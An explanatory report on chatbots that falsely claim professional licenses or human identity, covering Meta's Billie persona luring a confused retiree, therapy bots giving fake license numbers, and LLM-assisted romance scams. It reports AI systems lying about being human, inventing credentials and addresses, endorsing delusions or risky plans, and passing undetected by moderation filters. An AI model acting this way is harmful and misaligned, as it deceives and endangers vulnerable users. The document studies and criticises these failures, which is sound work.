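Other chatbots have made false claims like Emilie's. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, repeated the state's experiment for the news organization Spotlight PA, using a list of 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose a ready-made character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create a doctor, then listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when the reporter prompted them.

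A year earlier, a reporter had spent weeks talking to therapist characters on Instagram, where Meta's AI Studio lets users build their own chatbots. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* describes how the reporter told one of them, "I'm severely depressed," and asked if it was a licensed therapist. It falsely claimed to be a licensed psychologist with a doctorate, a board certification and more than 10 years of experience, and gave the license number LP94372. It promised that the conversation was completely confidential and offered to help the reporter look up the license number on a state licensing board's website.

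Most of the therapy bots that 404 Media pressed for credentials provided some, but the article gives no count. Spotlight PA's five sites don't establish a failure rate either. To estimate one, a researcher would have to ask a random sample of characters the same questions several times each, because a model's answers may vary between tries.

Both reporters also wrote some of the characters themselves. Someone who tells a chatbot to be a doctor and then asks whether it is one has requested fiction and received it. The chatbot's claim is then much weaker evidence of deception than the same claim from a ready-made character that a stranger finds through a search. It does show that the sites had not stopped their models from inventing license numbers, even for characters that their creators could publish to other people.

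Asking about a license is an ordinary precaution that a nervous patient might well take before saying any more, and these chatbots answered with a lie. The lie therefore matters even if, as a company might object, the reporters and the investigator all drew it out by asking. Unlike the deepfakes that use a real doctor's face, the chatbots also gave the patient no real person to look up.

### Whether a disclaimer changes what users believe

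Neither the company's statement nor the board's complaint includes evidence of what Emilie's users believed. Some users may have thought a human psychiatrist was typing. Others may have known that Emilie was software but taken the license to mean that some authority had tested it and approved it to assess patients. A notice that the character isn't a real person corrects only the first mistake. The second mistake is not absurd, since Delaware passed a law that forbids licensing a "nonhuman entity" to practice medicine.

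Labels changed how much people felt heard in an experiment by Yin and colleagues, though many participants in one by Festor and colleagues could not correctly recall what they had been told. In those experiments, nothing in the message contradicted the label. Character.AI showed the investigator a notice that everything was fiction, while Emilie told him that it had a Pennsylvania license. The notice looks the same in every chat, so regular users probably stop reading it, whereas Emilie's answer was a direct reply to his question. A cheap experiment could test which of the two people believe. Researchers could show volunteers the same chat with and without the notice, and with and without the license claim, then ask who or what wrote the replies and whether they would change their medication because of them.

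Lawyers who advise technology companies doubt that disclaimers are enough. Alston & Bird expects regulators to scrutinize disclaimers that a chatbot's behavior contradicts. Cooley warns that a disclaimer may even count against a company as evidence that it knew the law. On May 26, 2026, New York's Senate passed a bill that would stop operators from escaping liability by telling users they are talking to a chatbot. Dechert notes that the amended bill, S7263A, allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day but no longer lets individuals sue. The bill still needed the Assembly's approval.

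### Whether an honest chatbot can treat people

If Emilie had said it was an unlicensed program, the board would have lost its best evidence, but a depressed user could still have received good or bad advice. People allege that ChatGPT gave bad advice in the lawsuits over its medical answers. Falsely claiming a license is wrong however good the advice is, but that doesn't settle whether AI should provide therapy.

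The best-known evidence in favor comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The table shows the average change in symptom scores. Each score has its own scale, and a larger drop means more improvement.

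| Symptoms | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 | −7.93 | −4.22 |
| Anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 | −3.18 | −1.11 |
| Eating disorder | −9.83 | −1.66 | −10.23 | −3.70 |

Therabot's advantage of 3.5 points at four weeks is substantial on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, and some of the difference may come from the attention and hope that any treatment provides. The trial can't show that Therabot works as well as a human therapist, because no participant was assigned to one.

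Therabot's users also had more protection than Emilie's. The researchers screened out people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic, and staff monitored the conversations. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it had given medical advice. Specialists had spent years building Therabot, but staff still intervened about once for every four users.

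Chatbots do worse when researchers deliberately give them difficult cases. For *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Haber and colleagues (2025) wrote messages showing signs of delusions, suicidal thoughts and other serious symptoms. Human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, and commercial therapy bots less than 60%. One of the bots was a Character.AI persona called Therapist. When a user said he had just lost his job and asked about tall bridges in New York, another bot, Noni, said it was sorry about the job and named a bridge.

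The psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as troubled teenagers for *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025). He proposed six bad ideas to each of 10 chatbots. They endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%, and none opposed all six.

These findings are consistent with the Therabot trial. Moore and Clark chose hard cases and scored single responses, while the trial screened out the most dangerous cases and measured how adults felt after weeks of use. A chatbot could help most of its users and still fail the few who are in danger. The models in all three studies are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may handle the hard cases better. But the trial can't be used to defend Emilie, which nobody had designed as a treatment or tested on patients. A company that wants to claim benefits like Therabot's should have to run a trial of its own product.

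### What the state laws forbid

Some state legislatures bar AI from claiming or implying that it has a professional license, while others restrict AI therapy itself. By November 2026, seven states had laws restricting AI therapy. Dechert lists Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee among the states that have restricted AI in mental health care, though Tennessee's law mainly covers what a company claims.

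| Law | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 489 | Terms or phrases, in an AI product or its advertising, that imply a health care license or care from a licensed human | Health advice from AI that implies neither |
| Oregon, HB 2748 | AI using a professional nursing title | Other titles, and advice given without a title |
| Delaware, HB 191 | AI using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse", and AI practicing medicine or nursing | How much advice counts as practicing |
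| Tennessee, SB 1580 | Advertising or presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional | Emotional support from AI that makes no such claim |
| Nevada, AB 406 | Offering AI programmed to provide mental health care, or claiming that it can | Administrative use by licensed professionals; self-help material |
| Illinois, HB 1806 | AI therapy, unless a licensed professional conducts it; AI making therapeutic decisions on its own | Administrative help for therapists; peer support; religious counseling; public self-help material |

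Emilie would face legal trouble under California's law because it claimed to have a license. A version that discussed depression without calling itself a doctor would probably be legal there. Illinois would treat that version much more harshly if it offered therapy, and would treat Therabot the same way regardless of its trial results, unless a licensed professional was conducting the treatment.

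The laws on false credentials are easier to defend than the bans on AI therapy. An honest answer serves a patient better than a fake license number, and a company can check fairly easily whether its characters produce fake numbers. Role-players would lose a little realism. The bans keep help from some people who can't find or afford a therapist and would have improved with something like Therabot. The audits are a reason to accept that loss for now, at least for products that nobody has tested, but a law that treats tested and untested products alike gives companies little reason to run a trial.

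Both kinds of law also have trouble with general chatbots. Someone can tell an ordinary assistant about her panic attacks every night, and it may respond much as a therapist would, even if nobody advertised or programmed it for therapy. Nevada's law applies based on what a system is programmed to provide, so it may not cover that conversation.

Other states rely on disclosure. According to Health Law Advisor, new laws in Nebraska and Idaho require operators to clearly identify an AI if a reasonable person would take it for a human. Those laws take effect on July 1, 2027. They would do little about Emilie if Character.AI's notices are as prominent as the company claims.

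In March 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the CHATBOT Act in Congress, a bill closer to California's approach. It would bar companies from implying that a chatbot holds a license in health care, law, accounting, finance or insurance. According to Alston & Bird, the FTC could enforce it and affected individuals could sue. Pennsylvania's licensing law did not give Emilie's users a right to sue.

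The Food and Drug Administration may already have some power over chatbots like Emilie. Software intended to diagnose or treat a disease can count as a medical device, and Cooley points out that the agency judges intent from how a product is designed, promoted and used, as well as from its maker's claims. So far the agency has left most of the enforcement to the states. Utah has tried cooperation instead, agreeing to regulate the mental health app ElizaChat more flexibly if the company operates on set terms.

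## Meta's Big sis Billie: a chatbot that said it was a real woman

Unlike the investigator who questioned Emilie, Thongbue Wongbandue believed what a chatbot told him and acted on it. In March 2025 he left his home in New Jersey to visit Big sis Billie, a persona Meta had created for Facebook Messenger. The chatbot had assured him it was a real woman. He fell on the way to the train and died three days later. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed what happened using the chat transcript his family gave Reuters.

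### The invitation

Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef who had a stroke in 2017. His family says he recovered physically but never regained the focus he needed to cook, even at home. Apart from his wife and children, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he stayed up late messaging friends in Thailand. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighborhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

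Billie began as one of 28 AI personas that Meta launched in the fall of 2023, an older sister with the face of the model Kendall Jenner. Meta deleted the personas within a year but kept a variant of the sister, with a picture of another dark-haired woman. The variant had the same opening message, which introduced Billie as "your older sister and confidante".

It isn't clear how Wongbandue found the chatbot. His first message was the letter "T", apparently a typo, and according to his daughter, Julie, every reply the chatbot sent after that was flirtatious. At first he treated Billie as a sister and suggested a visit. The chatbot asked whether he meant a sisterly sleepover or something more. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked Billie. When he added that he would not die before they met, the chatbot professed feelings "beyond just sisterly love". He suggested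 they wait and meet first. Horwitz found no request from Wongbandue for romantic role-play or physical intimacy in the transcript, which is about a thousand words long.

The chatbot then offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He said he could visit instead, and it claimed to live 20 minutes away. He asked repeatedly whether Billie was real, and it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked for an address, it gave 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, in New York City, along with a door code, and asked if it should expect a kiss. A model can generate a plausible address as easily as a license number like Emilie's.

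On March 25 he began to pack. Linda reminded him that he no longer knew anyone in the city, and when she and Julie could not dissuade him, she hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him but persuaded him to carry an AirTag tracker. At 8:45 that evening he jogged off toward the station, pulling a suitcase. His family watched the tracker travel about two miles, stop beside a parking lot at Rutgers University a little after 9:15, and then reappear at a hospital. He had fallen and was not breathing when the ambulance arrived. Doctors restored his pulse but found him brain dead, and he died on March 28, after his family took him off life support.

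### What he could see, and what Meta allowed

A line at the top of the chat read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen, though the letters "AI" stayed under the name in small type. The profile picture had a blue check mark beside it, which Meta says signals that a profile is authentic. The mark was accurate in that Meta had made the character, but a confused man could easily have taken it to mean that Meta had confirmed the woman existed.

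The chat also appeared in the inbox where he expected to find people. When his family opened it, Billie was at the top, just above his relatives and friends. Alison Lee, who used to work in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that chatbots seem more human when they appear among private messages.

Meta set out rules for its chatbots in a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide what behavior was acceptable when they built and trained the models. The company's lawyers and chief ethicist were among those who approved it, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*. The document did not instruct chatbots to claim to be human, but it did not prohibit them from doing so or from proposing to meet users in person. It also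 allowed romantic conversations with children and false medical information, such as a claim that doctors treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals.

Two people familiar with the meetings told Horwitz that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers for launching companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

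Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on romance with children, Meta removed them and called them erroneous. It kept the provisions that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults. The company would not discuss Wongbandue's death or explain why its chatbots could claim to be real people. It said only that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", which did not address Billie's claim to be a real person. Four months after the death, Billie invited a Reuters reporter on a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

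Lawmakers called for a congressional investigation (Hoffman, 2025, *Meta AI Chatbot Posed as Woman, Invited 76-Year-Old to New York*). Senator Josh Hawley opened one within days, but it was mainly about children. By early December 2026, no lawsuit by Wongbandue's family had been reported. Section 230 would probably protect Meta less in such a suit than it protected OnlyFans, because Meta's own model wrote the messages.

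### What caused the death

The chat transcript and the location data from Wongbandue's tracker strongly suggest, but don't prove, that he was traveling to meet the chatbot. He brushed off questions about whom he was visiting, but said it was a friend in New York. The chatbot had given him an address there, and his family found no one else in his calls and texts whom he might have been visiting.

It is less certain that an honest answer would have kept him at home. Julie thinks it probably would have, and the transcript supports her, because he kept asking whether Billie was real and asked for the address only after the chatbot had reassured him. But the letters "AI" were on the screen the whole time, and he may have been too confused to understand or remember a correction. His family could not correct him because they learned about Billie only after the fall.

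The cause of the fall is unknown, and Horwitz quotes no witness. Wongbandue had covered about two miles in roughly half an hour, which is fast for a man of 76 with a suitcase in the dark, so he may have tripped because he was hurrying. Or he may have had another stroke. The death certificate lists "blunt force injuries of the neck" as the cause of death, which doesn't explain why he fell.

OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the chatbot's deception "directly led to" his injury and death. "Directly" is too strong because his fall is unexplained, but he very probably would not have been near that parking lot without the chatbot's invitation. A court would also ask whether Meta could have foreseen this kind of harm. The company could hardly have predicted the fall, but it could have predicted that people would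 try to meet a chatbot that kept proposing dates, and that some of them would be old or confused.

The invitation did at least as much damage as the false identity. An equally false claim to be a real woman on a ship in the Antarctic would have given Wongbandue no reason to leave the house. He would also have had little reason to accept an invitation from something he knew was a program.

### Whether affection deceives someone who knows

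Many users of companion chatbots know they are talking to software. If Wongbandue had known this too, it would be less clear that the chatbot deceived him by saying it had feelings for him.

Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. In external state deception, a robot misrepresents something outside itself, as Billie did by giving a false address. In superficial state deception, it signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as love. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity or state that it has, as when a robot turns its eyes away while its camera keeps recording.

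Danaher argues that the superficial kind is not really deception. People can't see into each other's minds, so they judge whether someone loves them by how that person behaves. He thinks a robot that consistently behaved lovingly would meet the same standard, and that it would be unfair to demand further proof of inner feelings only from the robot. He considers hidden state deception much worse and calls it a form of betrayal.

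Billie fails even this generous test. Someone who loved Wongbandue would have responded with concern when he wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, and would not have urged him to travel to an apartment where nobody was waiting. Danaher's third category may fit companion chatbots better than the robots he was writing about. Current and former Meta employees told Horwitz that the company's rules reflected its emphasis on getting people to use the chatbots more. If so, a user who knows that Billie is software may still not know the purpose of its affectionate messages.

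The philosopher Robert Sparrow takes a much stricter view in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), which is about robot pets for lonely old people. He argues that most of the comfort such a pet provides depends on its owner mistaking it, consciously or not, for a real animal, and that designing one is therefore unethical insofar as the design presupposes or encourages that mistake. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that professes love deceives by design, because its words comfort people only to the extent that they believe someone means them.

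That doesn't follow if people can be moved by things they know are unreal. A reader can cry over Anna Karenina without believing she existed. Raffaele Rodogno replies this way in *Social Robots, Fiction, and Sentimentality* (2016), comparing feelings for robot pets to feelings for fictional characters. On this account, a man who enjoys Billie's flirting may be no more deluded than someone who enjoys a romantic novel.

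Research on companion users gives this reply some support. *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes people who feel the full emotional weight of a relationship without treating the chatbot as conscious. By contrast, Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, argues from a survey of 344 Character.AI users that they experience intimacy with characters as a connection with real psychological consequences, not as fictional play. But fiction can have real consequences too, as when a novel leads someone to leave her husband.

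A better objection is that AI companions, unlike novels, ask things of their users. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants said that their companions often expressed needs, which made the participants feel responsible for the companions' well-being. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Another participant's companion told her that her parents, who disapproved of her going to a concert, might not understand how precious it was to her. Leibo and colleagues worried that a company can exploit users' feeling that they owe a persona something, and this worry applies even to users who know that the character is invented.

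### A user with impaired judgment

The comparison with fiction works only while the user can step outside the story. Two children playing shop can stop to ask whether the money is real. Wongbandue asked Billie several times whether it was real, and the chatbot replied in character. If an actress gave a confused man in the audience a false address and told him she really was waiting for him there, nobody would excuse her because she was in costume. Billie's lie would have been the same if Wongbandue had been in perfect health. His confusion matters because it made him less able to find the truth elsewhere, such as in the small "AI" label under Billie's name.

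Sparrow's argument fits Meta's conduct well, since the blue check and the assurances encouraged the mistake that worries him. It fits Wongbandue's conduct less well. Sparrow thinks people have at least a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and that those who indulge in a comforting illusion fail in that duty. A man waiting for a dementia screening may be unable to meet it, which puts more of the responsibility on the company. What happened was also wrong on Danaher's view, because the address and the claim to live nearby were external deceptions, whatever one thinks about the professed love.

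Meta could have prevented this without banning romantic role-play for everyone. A companion chatbot could drop the character whenever a user sincerely asks if it is human, and never propose a meeting in person. Some role-players would find that annoying, but they could say they wanted to stay in the story. The chatbot might misjudge who is sincere, but when someone has mentioned a stroke and confusion, it should treat the question as sincere.

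Some evidence suggests that recent models could manage this. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 distressed users, based on patterns in 40 reports of real people whose delusions chatbots had reinforced. Each simulated user talked to six chatbots, sometimes with a delusion and sometimes with the distress alone. When the user had a delusion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed it in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B, an older Meta model, did so in 41%, and three smaller models did so in 53% to 61%. Without the delusion, every model scored below 6%.

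Telling the models to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce how often they confirmed delusions. They confirmed delusions less often when told to check for delusional beliefs and then plan how to respond, but this did not fully restore their willingness to direct people to help. These users were simulated, and the basic instructions asked only for concise and natural replies. A companion chatbot is instructed to play a particular character, which may make it harder for it to contradict the user. Wongbandue's situation also differed because the chatbot itself was the source of his false belief.

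### Disclosure laws in late 2026

New York, California and the European Union now require some companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human. None of these requirements was in force when Wongbandue died.

New York's law, reproduced in New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires a clear and conspicuous notice that the user "is not communicating with a human". California's SB 243 applies only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22602*. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has a similar exception when it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI.

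| | New York | California, SB 243 | EU, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| When the duty applies | To every AI companion | If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | Unless a reasonably well-informed, observant person would find it obvious |
| Timing | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours in a continuing conversation | No fixed interval for adults; every three hours for users known to be minors | By the first interaction |
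| Who can enforce it | The state's attorney general | Injured users can sue | National authorities |

The right to sue gives Californians an advantage. Successful plaintiffs can also recover attorney's fees, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. In New York, users depend on the attorney general, who can seek injunctions and civil penalties, as Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* explains.

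Billie's chat already opened with a line about AI, so New York's rule might have changed little. Meta would have had to say more plainly that Wongbandue was not talking to a human, and perhaps keep the notice on the screen longer. If the chats were spread over several days, he would have seen the notice again each day. But a thousand-word conversation might not last the three hours needed to trigger a reminder.

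California and the EU both rely on what a reasonable person would understand, and such a person might have noticed the letters "AI". The standard therefore gives the least protection to the people most likely to be fooled. According to the introduction to the EU Act, providers should consider users who are vulnerable because of age or disability, if the system is also intended for them. Article 5 may be more useful, because it bans AI that exploits such vulnerabilities to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm.

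None of the three disclosure duties expressly forbids a chatbot from contradicting its own notice. A regulator could argue that a notice isn't clear if the next message denies it, but prohibiting the denial would be simpler. The laws also don't require companies to say anything about feelings. PlainStamp's *New York AI Companion Models*, a compliance guide, offers sample wording saying that a companion is "unable to feel human emotion", but the section in force in New York doesn't require this.

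Both states are still changing their rules. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* that New York and California each enacted a child-safety law for AI in October 2026, but these would not help a 76-year-old man. The federal government may also challenge state laws in court. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to do so. Wongbandue lived in New Jersey, so none of these three laws would necessarily cover someone in his position today.

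### Whether reminders help

New York's three-hour reminder is based on the assumption that people who have grown attached to a chatbot benefit from hearing again that it isn't human. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper published in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think it would be a mistake to expect mandatory reminders to do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and they fear that reminders could add to the distress of people who are already isolated.

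The researchers have two main worries about reminding people that a chatbot isn't human. First, people may confide more in something they know isn't human, and so become more attached to it, as Michigan State University (2026) explains. Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments on fear of judgment make this plausible. Second, a reminder may hurt a lonely person by pointing out that the one who comforts her doesn't exist. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. One message can't show that a reminder contributed to the death, and the researchers call for more evidence.

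No published experiment appears to have tested repeated reminders on people already attached to a companion. The closest evidence comes from politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and hide that aim.

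Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with one. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt toward the chatbot. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label. Companion users who already know they are talking to an AI may react to a reminder in much the same way, but the result is little evidence of how a label would affect someone like Wongbandue, who did not know.

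Revealing the chatbot's instructions had a much larger effect. It cut the change in opinion to 6.3 points and made people feel about 5 points colder toward the chatbot than the label alone did. A companion app could try something similar by telling users that the company designed the character to keep them talking, but nobody has shown that this would work on someone who has talked to the character every night for a year.

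How a chatbot talks may matter more than any banner saying it is an AI. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents rated two chatbots, one that used the language of a relationship and one that was open about not being human. They liked and trusted the first more and felt closer to it, but did not find it significantly more helpful. Talking openly about not being human may therefore reduce attachment without making a chatbot's advice seem much less useful, at least on first impression.

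People's first reactions to an AI may not predict how attached they become. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers randomly varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with participants. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to it. The relationship-seeking versions made people more likely to do so if they had used the AI repeatedly, but not if they had used it once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or many, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, a single-afternoon trial of reminders could easily miss both their benefits and their harms.

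## Romance scams run with language models

Many people who run romance scams now use language models to help them get victims' money. A scammer knows that the partner is invented and intends the victim to pay, so the law is clearer here than in Billie's case, where nobody at Meta was trying to take Thongbue Wongbandue's savings. It is harder to say how much of the deception comes from AI, since people usually run the persona and victims rarely learn who or what wrote the messages.

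### Why most of the work is conversation

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a scam in which a scammer builds affection over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Many people call it "pig butchering", a name the researchers avoid because it dehumanizes victims.

The scam has three stages. In the hook, workers contact huge numbers of strangers, for example with a text that seems meant for someone else, and drop anyone who looks poor or skeptical. In the line, they message the remaining targets every day for weeks or months, posing as a friend or lover who does well from investing. In the sinker, a senior scammer takes over and brings the victim to a fake trading platform. The first investments appear to grow, and the victim can often withdraw a little money. When the victim tries to withdraw more, the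 scammers invent fees or freeze the account.

The line takes so much labor because every target needs daily attention and many never pay. The researchers mapped one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using floor plans that former captives sketched and staff numbers that its human resources workers confirmed. They found that 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line. The other 13% ran the sinker, laundered the money, maintained the technology and managed everyone else.

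The paper's summary presents 87% as the share for scam labor in general, but a single operation can't establish that. The broader pattern is better supported, because insiders consistently described junior workers handling the first two stages and then passing the victim to a manager.

### What insiders said about AI

Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. Charities and survivor networks helped find them, so they may not be typical of everyone in the business.

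The researchers asked about AI in 34 of the interviews, starting in late 2024. All 34 insiders said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to translate, polish their wording and draft replies from the conversation so far. Brief video calls with a swapped face were also routine. But none of the insiders described an AI that ran the whole line stage by itself. They said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. They also thought the sinker was too important to leave to a machine.

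An investigation by the Associated Press and the PBS program FRONTLINE found that AI was more deeply integrated into the scammers' work. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam center in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and had four days to make each target fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people while supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in one month.

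His software used American AI models, mainly ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The security nonprofit C4ADS (2026), which examined such software for the investigation, found that one product could translate more than 100 languages. The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* reports that these tools could also generate automated replies, help develop believable characters and track each worker's performance. The reporters found no evidence that the AI companies had broken the law, and the companies' terms prohibit illegal use.

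Ella's messages don't count as mediation, even though a man sent them and software only translated or drafted them, because he did not mean what they said.

### A week with a human and an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could run the line stage alone. They recruited 36 volunteers, mostly through a university. Four took part in a pilot and 10 of the rest dropped out, which left 22. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person from the university with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants did not know that one partner was an AI.

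Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' methods, but the conversations stayed platonic. An ethics board had approved the deception, staff watched the chats for signs of distress, and participants learned the truth at the end.

The researchers measured trust with three standard questionnaires. One covered emotional trust and how reliable the partner seemed, another covered trust in people met online, and the third covered how connected participants felt during the conversations. The AI's average across the three was significantly higher (p = 0.007). It also scored significantly higher on emotional trust and connection, but its leads on reliability and online trust were too small to rule out chance.

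On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app, which stood in for the fake trading platform. About 10 people (46%) installed the AI's app, and about 4 (18%) installed the human's. The strength of this result depends on how many people installed both. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would occur about 18% of the time. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some participants may have preferred the productivity tool itself.

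The experiment does not show that AI is better at winning trust than a real scammer. The human partners took part as part of their ordinary jobs, and the researchers acknowledge that these partners had neither the months of practice nor the desperation of a worker in a scam compound. Participants sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages, so they may have trusted it more partly because they talked to it more. But an AI that keeps people talking would still be useful to a scammer.

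The study also does not show how many people would hand over money. Installing a free app takes little effort, and volunteers in a university study had good reason to assume that their partners were safe. The researchers argue that their participants were probably harder to fool than typical victims because they were more used to technology. That may be true, but scammers pick out people who respond eagerly, while these participants had agreed to keep talking for a week.

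The experiment does show that a model from early 2025 could pass as human for a week with people who weren't expecting an AI. A few participants became suspicious, but nearly all of them dismissed their suspicions. One asked the AI whether it was using AI to answer, and believed its claim to be typing between work projects. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," the participant wrote afterwards. When the AI forgot someone's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and the participant accepted the explanation.

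After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, but hindsight alone would not make people right so often, so the participants must have noticed real differences without realizing what they meant. People might do better if they thought to ask earlier whether a partner was an AI. Identifying the AI would still be harder outside the study, where nobody tells victims that exactly one of two friends is an AI.

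### Denials and filters

In a separate test, the researchers gave the same human persona to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. They then asked each model whether it was an AI in five ways, 20 times each. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 answers.

The models were following instructions to stay in character, so the result shows that whoever wrote the instructions could decide whether the model told the truth about being an AI. It doesn't show that the models would deny being AI without such instructions. It is odd to leave that decision to customers when an AI company could train its models to answer honestly whatever the customer wants, at least when the person asking is sincere. All three models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

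The researchers also tested three filters that companies offer for catching harmful text. They used a language model to generate 250 week-long conversations covering the hook and line, and experts checked a sample for realism. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% of the conversations, Google's Perspective 1.6% and OpenAI's moderation tool 18.8%. The researchers judged every flag to be a mistake, so they put the detection rate at zero. In one case, OpenAI's tool had classified a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

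Llama Guard detected cruder scams more often, flagging 97.6% of conversations containing fake tax demands and 75.6% of those about an online purchase. The other two tools detect abusive language rather than fraud, and caught neither kind.

A detection rate of zero may slightly understate the performance of OpenAI's tool, which flagged 47 of the 250 romance-baiting conversations but only one of 250 ordinary ones. It flagged them for the wrong reason, and the ordinary conversations may have been shorter, but it was evidently responding to something in the scams.

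A filter that checks one message at a time will have trouble detecting these scams, because asking whether someone slept well isn't suspicious until money comes up weeks later. Gressel and colleagues suggest checking the whole conversation for fast intimacy followed by talk of money. That could help a dating site, but it may not help the company that supplies the model, because a human scammer handles the money and may do so without AI.

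Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, built a filter for relationships. They tested it with 110 requests, some from people who wanted to manipulate somebody and the rest from people who feared somebody was manipulating them. Compared with a general safety instruction, the filter raised the refusal rate for manipulative requests by 33.6 percentage points and the rate of protective help for worried users by 39.1 points. An automated judge found no harmful help after filtering, but the filter used that judge's scores to decide what to block, so it was likely to do well by the judge's standards. A gang running its own model could also leave the filter out.

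### Two victims and what AI did

David Cruz, a former first responder in Florida, lost $47,000 in early 2025 to a woman he knew as Bonnie Fleck. He sent her cash and Bitcoin after she told him she needed money for work in Australia, according to Q105's *Florida Senior Loses $47,000 in AI-Powered Dating Scam* (2025). AARP, the American organization for older people, describes what is evidently the same case. David was cautious at first, but a video call reassured him. When Bonnie asked to borrow $25,000 to pay her workers, he was confident she would repay him because he believed she was about to earn millions.

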